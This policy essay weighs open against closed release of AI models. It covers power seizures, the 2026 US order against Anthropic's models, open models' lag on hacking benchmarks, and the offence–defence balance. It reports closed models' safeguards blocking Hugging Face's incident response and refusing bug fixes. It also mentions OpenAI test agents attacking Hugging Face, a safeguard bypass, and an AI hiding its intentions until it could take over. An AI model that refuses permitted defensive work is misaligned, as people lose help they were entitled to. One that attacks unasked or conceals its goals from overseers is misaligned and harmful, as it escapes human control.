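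Buying AI systems from several suppliers would keep a loyalty hidden in one supplier's systems from reaching every part of an army. It would offer less protection against a head of state with legal authority over all of the suppliers.

### Governments and closed models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that an authoritarian state could secretly train a model for its own forces, as the company's July statement warned. Outsiders could not test such a model and might not know it existed. The state could use it for years to monitor opponents or hack its neighbours.

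No American company can prevent this by keeping its models closed or by publishing them. Keeping them closed can at least avoid giving the state a better starting point. Open release might give the state's opponents better tools, but the state could download the same weights and add them to whatever it already has.

#### The US order of June 2026

Democratic governments have power over closed models too. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping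 US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

Fable 5 had been public for three days. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws found in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that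 the government had not published the order. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the government had better evidence.

The order also applied export controls broadly. The Commerce Department used them to cut off people who only ask a model questions over the internet, though Kevin Wolf reads the controls as not covering those people.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. The two models no longer needed an export licence, according to the letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

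In the last days before the restrictions ended, the government allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5. This was a mild and brief form of exclusive access, and it may have served a good purpose. But it shows that a government can choose who uses a leading closed model without seizing the weights or passing a law. A government planning to hold on to power could use the same authority to cut off its opponents.

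Such authority is valuable if a model really is dangerous, since one letter can remove the model from the market within hours. But governments may not use this authority where the danger is greatest. The June order concerned a narrow method of bypassing one model's safeguards. OpenAI announced its own pauses after its agents attacked another company, and in September President Trump told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

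### Whether open release would prevent a seizure of power

If Anthropic had already published the weights of Fable and Mythos, the June order would have had little effect on people who held copies. Open release also reduces the advantage a plotter gets from exclusive access, because a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign government can run the same model. But a company with 80,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips could fill 10,000 of the eight-chip servers that Kimi K3 needs, while a newspaper might afford one, so the company could do 10,000 times as much work with the same weights.

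A developer can also publish one model while keeping a stronger one for itself. To prevent this, it would have to publish each new model as soon as training finished, before it could test the model properly. Even then, the developer could use its computing power to improve the model faster than most of the people who downloaded it.

Open release may help some plotters. Under closed release, a developer can refuse to serve a ruler or end the ruler's access, although this offers little protection if the ruler controls the developer. A ruler who has downloaded the weights can train the model to stop refusing to help with a coup, and nobody else can switch it off.

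| Route to power | Under closed release | Under open release |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers who obey one leader | The developer can refuse or end access, unless the leader controls it | The leader can retrain a copy that nobody can withdraw |
| Hidden loyalty | Outsiders depend on the developer for an audit | Anyone can examine the weights, but a loyalty that nobody finds spreads to every user |
| Exclusive access | Possible if rivals are far enough behind | Weaker, but more computing power or an unreleased model still gives an advantage |

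Seizure of power is therefore possible under either open or closed release. The case closest to being unique to closed release is a coup by the only company with a certain model. Publishing that model could prevent the coup if the company had no other important advantage. Several closed developers with equally strong models could also prevent it, provided they did not cooperate in the coup. A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with obedient AI could use an open or a closed model. Open and closed release differ mainly in who is likely to attempt a seizure and how likely it is to succeed.

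This affects the earlier example, in which an additional 1.5% yearly risk from the people in control of the closed model raised its total from 0.5% to the 2% of open release. That calculation assumed that open release would remove the additional risk completely. Suppose instead that the yearly risk of a catastrophic seizure of power is s under closed release, and that a fraction k of it remains under open release. Closed release then has the lower yearly risk as long as

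0.5% + s < 2% + k × s

or, if k is less than 1,

s < 1.5% / (1 − k)

If open release removes all of the danger, k is 0 and the limit for s is 1.5%, as before. If half the danger remains, the limit is 3%, and if four fifths remains, it is 7.5%. If open release helps so many rulers that seizures become more likely overall, k is greater than 1, and in this example closed release has the lower risk however large s is.

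## How long restriction lasts and what the delay is worth

Closed release can hold back malicious outsiders only until somebody publishes a model that is just as good. Many people who favour open release conclude that keeping weights closed buys a little time and nothing more. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some months after a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open model gains it too.
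2. No single developer can prevent this by keeping its own model closed.
3. Nobody does anything in those months that makes the harm less likely or less severe.

If all three premises are true, restriction only postpones the harm. People who make the argument usually leave out the last premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Measurements of the lag in hacking

The most detailed figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study of two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. UK AISI gave each open model the same tests as older closed models, found the closed model that did about as well, and counted the months between the two release dates.

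One set of tests consists of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and breaking into websites. They range from 18 that someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security could do to eight that need a specialist with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

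The other tests are simulated networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Averaged over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The headline lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025, therefore describes the best open model of the time, and weaker open models could be further behind.

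The open models were also cheaper. An attempt on the network that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so a criminal running an open model on a private server would pay a different amount. Still, an attacker who waits half a year may get the same ability for less money and without safeguards.

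The simulated networks had no staff defending them, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. This makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company, but it affects open and closed models alike, so it probably distorts the lag between them less. UK AISI trusted the network results less than the short-task results because it had only a few networks. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or just lost track of a long plan. It had not tried to get the best possible performance from the open models, so their true lag may have been slightly shorter.

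UK AISI also warned against using the result as a forecast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. Nobody knew in July whether open models would follow at the usual pace.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", a multi-step cyberattack test. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

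The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn points for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and the leading American models scored 76%. The American models reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, on an average of 20 flaws, while K3 reached it on none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set.

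K3 did far better on general tests than on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain this, since Claude's safeguards would have kept advanced hacking out of any answers that Moonshot AI copied.

Results for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, depended on who tested it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's own figures, in which the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws. It beat Claude Fable 5, which was only two months old, so there was no lag on this test. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which combined many hacking tests into one index for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. The index is the better guide, because a developer can choose which test to publicise and can train for it.

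The jump of April 2026 has since reached open models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares Moonshot AI's newest open model with Anthropic's restricted model of June on three new simulated networks. The two did about equally well. These networks are better protected than "The Last Ones". *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one runs antivirus software on every machine, and that a successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest network.

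Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared. UK AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July. K3.1 Pro caught up even though Moonshot AI had deliberately reduced the model's hacking skills before publishing the weights.

### Why estimates of the lag disagree

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability range from two months to ten. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day an open model's weights were released to the first day a public closed model had an equal score. On release, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 by this measure. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Any single figure for the lag is therefore an average or a snapshot.

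The measured delay also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by more than statistical error. By that rule, the best open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. If an open model has to score higher than the closed one, the average rises to six months.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. Some of the difference could also come from badly configured servers, which can lower an open model's scores. People who run private tests often use other companies' servers so that the model's developer never sees the questions.

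| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks, K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Raschka | General ability, K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 2 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
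| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

A model's lag in one field is also a poor predictor of its lag in another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts that model level with an American model from December 2025 in overall ability but with one from February 2026 in hacking, so its lag was two months shorter in hacking. Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than in overall ability. Estimating how soon an open model could help build a biological weapon therefore requires measuring that ability directly, and far fewer measurements have been published in biology than in hacking.

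All of these comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so the true lag is longer. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview, which was never released to the public, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic presumably had the model for some time before the announcement. If K3.1 Pro is also as good as Mythos Preview, the lag from the announcement on 7 April to 4 November was seven months, two more than the comparison with Mythos 5 suggests. A longer lag gives defenders extra time only if the developer shares the model with them. Otherwise it mainly increases the developer's own power.

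Nobody can yet measure how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, which is the useful number for a release decision. Trends in the gap between open and closed models conflict. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published its R1 model, and has grown since, while UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability shrank. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models 4.4 months behind. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because such short trends often break and Mozilla campaigns for open source.

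Half a year is a reasonable working assumption for how long restriction lasts. Open models have caught up so far, but only because some well-funded companies kept choosing to publish their models.

### Why the least cautious developer decides

In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all mean well, one of them is likely to overestimate the benefits and go ahead.

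Suppose that ten developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and that publishing any one of them would do harm equal to −1 on some scale. None of the developers knows this. Each makes its own estimate, which is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and each publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer then makes the mistake of publishing 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N developers does so is

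1 − 0.841^N

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Although no developer in this example is reckless or greedy, the one that makes the largest error in favour of publishing decides for all ten, because the other nine can't reverse the release. Real developers read many of the same test results, so their errors are less independent and a mistaken release is less likely. But publishing can bring a company customers and prestige, so some might publish a model they consider harmful.

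Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended a principle of conformity, under which each party tries to act as the whole group would, for example by discussing the decision or taking a vote. A developer that can't consult the others can demand stronger evidence of benefit before it publishes. In the example, ten developers would bring the total risk of a mistaken release back to 16% if each published only when its estimate was above about 1.1 instead of zero, but all ten would have to take part.

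So one developer may be able to delay the spread of an ability, but cannot prevent it. On 3 December, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot AI had not published K3.1 Pro and Ergo had been the next best open model, the lag would have been 84 days longer. The actual added delay would probably have been shorter, since another Chinese model may well rank between the two.

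The few companies near the top could delay the spread much longer if they all held back, and so could the governments that regulate them. Mozilla notes that by September 2026 the US government had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. A US ban would not bind Chinese developers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if they are applied at the right points in the chain.

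The premise is therefore true of one developer and much less clearly true of all of them together.

### What defenders can do in half a year

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that dangerous abilities spread. The first developer to reach an ability needs enormous amounts of computing power, but the cost of matching it then falls until many others can afford it. In a 2025 essay, she called this interval an "adaptation buffer". She thought that trying to stop the spread for good would require ever more intrusive controls, so society should treat the buffer as a limited time to prepare. She accepts the first two premises but rejects the last.

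How much the buffer helps depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose a defence takes D months to prepare, counted from when the danger is first seen in a closed model. If the developer publishes the model at once, the public is exposed for D months. If open models arrive after a lag of L months, the public is exposed to people with open models for only D − L months, or not at all if the defence is ready first. The next table uses a lag of five months and invented but plausible times for each defence.

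| Defence | Time needed | Exposure after a five-month lag | Share of exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of one software flaw | 1 month | None | 100% |
| Installation of repairs across a large organisation | 8 months | 3 months | 63% |
| Stockpile of protective masks and suits | 3 years | 31 months | 14% |
| Factories able to make a new vaccine quickly | 5 years | 55 months | 8% |

The half-year lag is generally long enough to fix software. Programmers can often repair a flaw within days or weeks of learning about it, although hospitals and factories may take many months to install the repair. Defenses against biological threats can take much longer to develop. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators approved the first widely used vaccines in December. Even that exceptionally fast effort took about twice as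 long as the usual lag, and most of the world waited longer for enough doses.

The lag also recurs with every new ability. If open models are always about five months behind, defenders with closed models always get to search software for flaws first. If they use each delay to repair what they find, attackers find fewer flaws, so even a short delay can prevent some attacks rather than only postpone them. For epidemics, a five-month delay changes the final probability very little when the defence takes five years, as the half-year restriction in the 20-year example showed.

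Even if the lag stays the same, governments can improve these numbers by ordering masks before a closed model shows that the danger is real. Open developers can also lengthen the lag in a single field, for example by removing biology from their training data while publishing everything else. If that works, open models could match the best closed ones in programming within months but take years to match them in work with viruses.

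### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to selected defenders and widens access later, if at all.

The largest example of restricted release so far is Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with trusted defenders. GLM-5.3, the first open model that Anthropic credited with the same ability to build complete attacks, came less than six months later. That was enough time to repair many of the flaws the defenders had found, so a criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to search the repaired software won't find those flaws.

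Getting everyone else to install the repairs is the difficult part. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was. In each ExploitBench task, the model is given a vulnerable version of the browser software and the change that repairs it, and has to work out an attack. A criminal would do the same to target people who are slow to update. As open models get better at such tasks, people have less time to install a published repair before attackers can exploit the flaw. The rise in attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November involved only known weaknesses, so the delay had not helped those victims.

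Z.ai planned a much shorter delay of two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. It gave selected partners early access and invited open-source maintainers to have one of its models check their code. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who saw the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

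Two weeks is long enough to make urgent repairs to a few programs, but too short for most organisations to install them. It adds only about a tenth to a lag of five months. Its main value may be as a precedent that other open developers can follow with longer delays. K3.1 Pro also had a gap, of 11 days. Moonshot AI offered the model through its own app and paid interface in October and promised the weights by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until then, nobody outside the company could use their own copy to check its claims about the model's reduced hacking skills.

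A staged release also leaves out most potential victims. Large technology companies got Mythos Preview, but a small clinic had to hope that its suppliers were among the partners or would fix their products in time. Adding partners would help but would also make leaks more likely.

### Whether small disasters would come first

Scott Alexander's August 2026 essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, gives a reason to worry less about the short lag. Alexander expects the first serious misuse of open models to cause limited damage, and governments to respond with restrictions before anything much worse happens.

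His argument rests on the view that people hate making sacrifices to prepare for a disaster that hasn't happened, but demand action once one has, and often go too far. He cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face attack. Campaigning for restrictions in advance is therefore slow and unpopular, and he thinks it is worth the effort only where acting after the first disaster would be too late.

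In his view, hacking does not meet that condition. Criminals might cause billions of dollars in damage, but he thinks governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

Alexander finds biological attacks more frightening but applies the same reasoning. Many classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not spread from person to person, so one attack can't easily kill millions. And before AI makes biological attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective. Someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax might then kill two, and he expects that to be enough to cause a panic and a ban.

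Alexander thinks the best objection is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while models are between two and a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack would then be catastrophic. He accepts this risk but thinks AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. Even if it doesn't, he expects the hacking alone to alarm governments.

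A rough calculation shows how much depends on speed. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. Suppose each doubling takes 5.7 months, which is how quickly the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete has doubled since 2024, according to research reported by The Decoder. The nine doublings then take a little over four years. If AI-assisted biological attacks occur at random, once every two years on average, the chance of at least one within t years is

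1 − e^(−t/2)

Over those four years, the chance is 88%, so a warning is likely. It would fall to 53% if models covered the same range in 18 months, and to 22% if a single new generation covered it in six months. Progress in biology may not be as gradual as progress in hacking, and investigators may not be able to trace the first attack in this period to AI. More frequent attacks would make a warning more likely, as Alexander says, but each one could also cause a catastrophe.

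Governments would also have to act on the warning, and their record so far is mixed. Shortly before Alexander wrote, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, had signed an open letter in favour of open weights. The US government decided against a ban around the time of the Hugging Face attack or soon after. AI-assisted attacks then surged in the autumn, which is closer to the kind of shock Alexander had in mind. The surge may still lead to restrictions, but it had not led to a ban by early December.

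Alexander makes an exception for AI takeover. He does not expect a small failed attempt to come first, because a system clever enough to take control would have strong reason to hide its intentions until it could succeed. The Hugging Face attack shows that less capable systems can give a warning by accident, but it is no reason to expect one from a more capable system.

Banning new open models after a warning would not prevent misuse of existing ones, because every published copy would stay in circulation. Suppose a terrorist group downloads a model that makes its attack twice as deadly and then needs two years to prepare. If the effectiveness of open models doubles every 5.7 months, those available on the day of the attack would be about 18 times as effective as the one the group used. A government that banned open weights the next morning could at best stop open models from improving further,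 and other groups could keep using the models they already had.

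## Whether defenders with the same models can hold attackers back

Once a developer publishes a model, a hospital's security staff can run it just as a criminal can. Many supporters of open release expect defenders to gain more from this, so that attackers would mostly fail even if there were thousands of them. Whether they are right depends on the offence–defence balance, or how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it.

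### How the balance changes as both sides grow stronger

One way to measure the balance between attackers and defenders is to compare their costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the ratio is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this ratio can change when both sides increase their existing efforts. Researchers had mostly treated it as fixed by the technology of the period.

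For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because invaders can go around it. If both countries double their spending, the defender can finish the wall, and even an army twice as large may then have trouble getting in.

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the same idea to zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defenders find and repair D, with each side searching at random. The defenders will have repaired a fraction D/N of the flaws the attacker finds, so the number the attacker can still use is, on average,

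A × (1 − D/N)

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives the following results.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defenders find | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 90 | 5 |

When both sides search poorly, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defenders. In the last row, the defenders have a better model or more time, as they might before an open model catches up.

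The formula assumes that the two searches are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely when both use the same model. If a program's maintainers search it with GLM-5.3 and fix what they find, a criminal who later searches it with GLM-5.3 will probably find little new.

The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers constantly do. In the long run, defenders win clearly only if they can find most flaws faster than programmers create them. The surge of announcements in October 2026 showed that many flaws had gone undetected, but not how many remain, so nobody can say whether software has passed the point where better tools start to favour defenders.

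### Why defending against an epidemic is harder

Only one defender has to find a flaw in a web browser, because the maintainers can offer the same repair to every user. Suppose 100 teams check the browser and each has a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. Large numbers help the defenders here, as they helped the attackers in the earlier calculation with millions of holders.

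The more places an epidemic reaches, the less likely defenders are to stop it in all of them. Suppose travellers carry a new virus to 100 cities, each of which has a 97% chance of stopping it. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Infected travellers from any city that fails will also keep arriving in the others.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later research, but one of their conditions for defenders to win eventually is that defenders can cover every point where an attack might succeed. A program has a limited number of flaws to fix. In an epidemic, defenders would have to protect billions of people, and a vaccine usually works against only one virus or a few related ones.

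If defenders can't cover everything, growth on both sides may keep helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably works this way. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile. If the attacker fires ten missiles, one gets through on average. If the attacker fires 100, an average of ten get through.

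### The case for giving defenders open models

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious actors. If so, the best a government can do is equip the defenders.

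Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and signed by many technology companies, makes a similar case. Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. The signatories acknowledge that open models carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of weights they publish. But they argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

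Their other security argument is that closed models are not safe by default. Someone could break into or misuse them, or they could fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few such models, each is a single point of failure.

A US government order in June showed how defenders can lose access to a closed model. After the order, no Anthropic customer could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for 18 days, including those who used them for defence. A company with its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected. But competition among closed models also reduces this danger, because a customer who loses one can switch to another.

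The argument that defenders with comparable models can hold attackers back supports giving defenders access, but not necessarily open release. A closed developer can provide that access without publishing the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Open release has a clear advantage only where closed developers can't or won't serve the defenders who need help.

#### What the signatories stand to gain

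Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports that about 25 companies signed at first, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. Many of them would make money from the policy they recommend. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that NVIDIA sells chips to everyone, and that Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models.

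*25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that NVIDIA plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open models and the software and services around them. Microsoft rents out computing power for running open models, and these models also make it less dependent on OpenAI, which it partly owns. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that mostly can't afford to train a large model themselves.

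OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, were missing from the first list but signed later. Anthropic did not sign. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed. They should know what defenders lack, though they sell more when people worry about attacks.

### How Hugging Face investigated its own break-in

Hugging Face, one of the first companies to sign, had recently needed an open model for its own defence. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes the July break-in. An AI system that screens the company's security data had helped detect the intruders. The staff wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had done.

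They first tried leading closed models through paid interfaces. The work required sending the models real attack commands and malicious code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the log's passwords and other credentials within the company.

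Hugging Face did not know which model its attackers had used when it published this account. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own test agents, running closed models without the filters that OpenAI's customers face. Hugging Face could only get closed models with safeguards.

The case quickly became part of the political argument. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, mentioned it while arguing that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Sacks added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. He also accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

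Hugging Face itself drew a narrower conclusion. It advised companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and stressed that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

A closed developer could solve part of the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. Some victims would still not have applied in time, and a company that has just lost some of its passwords may not want to send the rest to an outside provider. Open models are clearly useful in these cases, but GLM-5.2 helped with the investigation and did not keep the attackers out. Hugging Face also had the hardware to run it, and a reader of its account of the attack asked what smaller victims without that hardware were supposed to do.

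### Amodei's reply about biology

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the letter within days. Revell (2026) reported on 28 July, in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*, that Amodei denied ever calling for a ban on open models but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more. In the statement Anthropic published, he wrote that wide access seemed at least as likely to help attackers more.

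He gave the example of biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. An open model would give attackers and defenders the same advice at the same time, but the defenders would then have to run trials, build factories and vaccinate whole countries.

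Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thought China might agree to them because biological weapons threaten it too.

Tests like these can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, provided the testers retrain it as an attacker would. They don't measure how fast a government could vaccinate its population, which also affects the balance between attackers and defenders, so a test result alone would not settle whether a release is acceptable.

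Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument too. As 吕 notes, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations approaching $1 trillion, and those valuations depended on customers paying high prices for closed models. Open models that are nearly as good threaten those prices.

Amodei denies that he is protecting his business. He opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open models, because a ban would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping terrorists. But mandatory tests could act like a ban on the strongest open models if those models failed because anyone can retrain them. Scott Alexander also found Anthropic's position ambiguous in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He noted that the company supports open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

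Both sides would profit from winning this dispute, so self-interest is a reason to check both sides' claims but not to favour either. On biology, the evidence favours Amodei, because nobody has ever protected a whole population against a new virus within weeks.

### Whether stronger closed systems could contain weaker open ones

Defenders may not need everyone to have a good model if they have a much better one themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used this idea to defend *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with Alexander and others in April 2025. In the scenario, companies build superhuman AI by 2027, and humanity is either thriving or dead by 2030.

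A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* that the AI 2027 scenario almost entirely ignored open models. In February 2028, one of the scenario's closed AIs can provide plans for mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might destroy the biosphere. The critic argued that if open models stayed about a year behind closed ones, anyone could get the same plans by February 2029, yet this doesn't happen in the scenario.

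Kokotajlo replied in the comments that by then an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence, it would probably discover any terrorist group building a biological weapon. If a group made mirror life, the superintelligences could stop it or at least keep people safe. He also thought that in the scenario's darker ending they would attack terrorist groups and rival companies that posed a real threat. He said twice that he was not confident about this.

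For the years before 2028, he argued instead that few groups want to build such a virus at all. He would worry much more if someone convinced him that ten groups, for example, wanted to build one and lacked only the know-how.

Even ten groups would be hard to stop through surveillance. If each group has a 95% chance of being caught, and the groups act independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If each has a 99% chance of being caught, the chance that at least one escapes is still almost 10%. Not every group that escapes would succeed, but surveillance has to be nearly perfect to make a large difference.

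#### The critic's answer

The critic returned to the exchange in February 2026, arguing in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* that containing open models in this way assumes a country such as the United States would watch most of their users worldwide and intervene by force where necessary. The scenario never mentions such a system, which the critic compared to a lighter version of the "high-tech panopticon" imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Few AI leaders say they want one, and Amodei has warned that even democracies should be very careful with AI surveillance.

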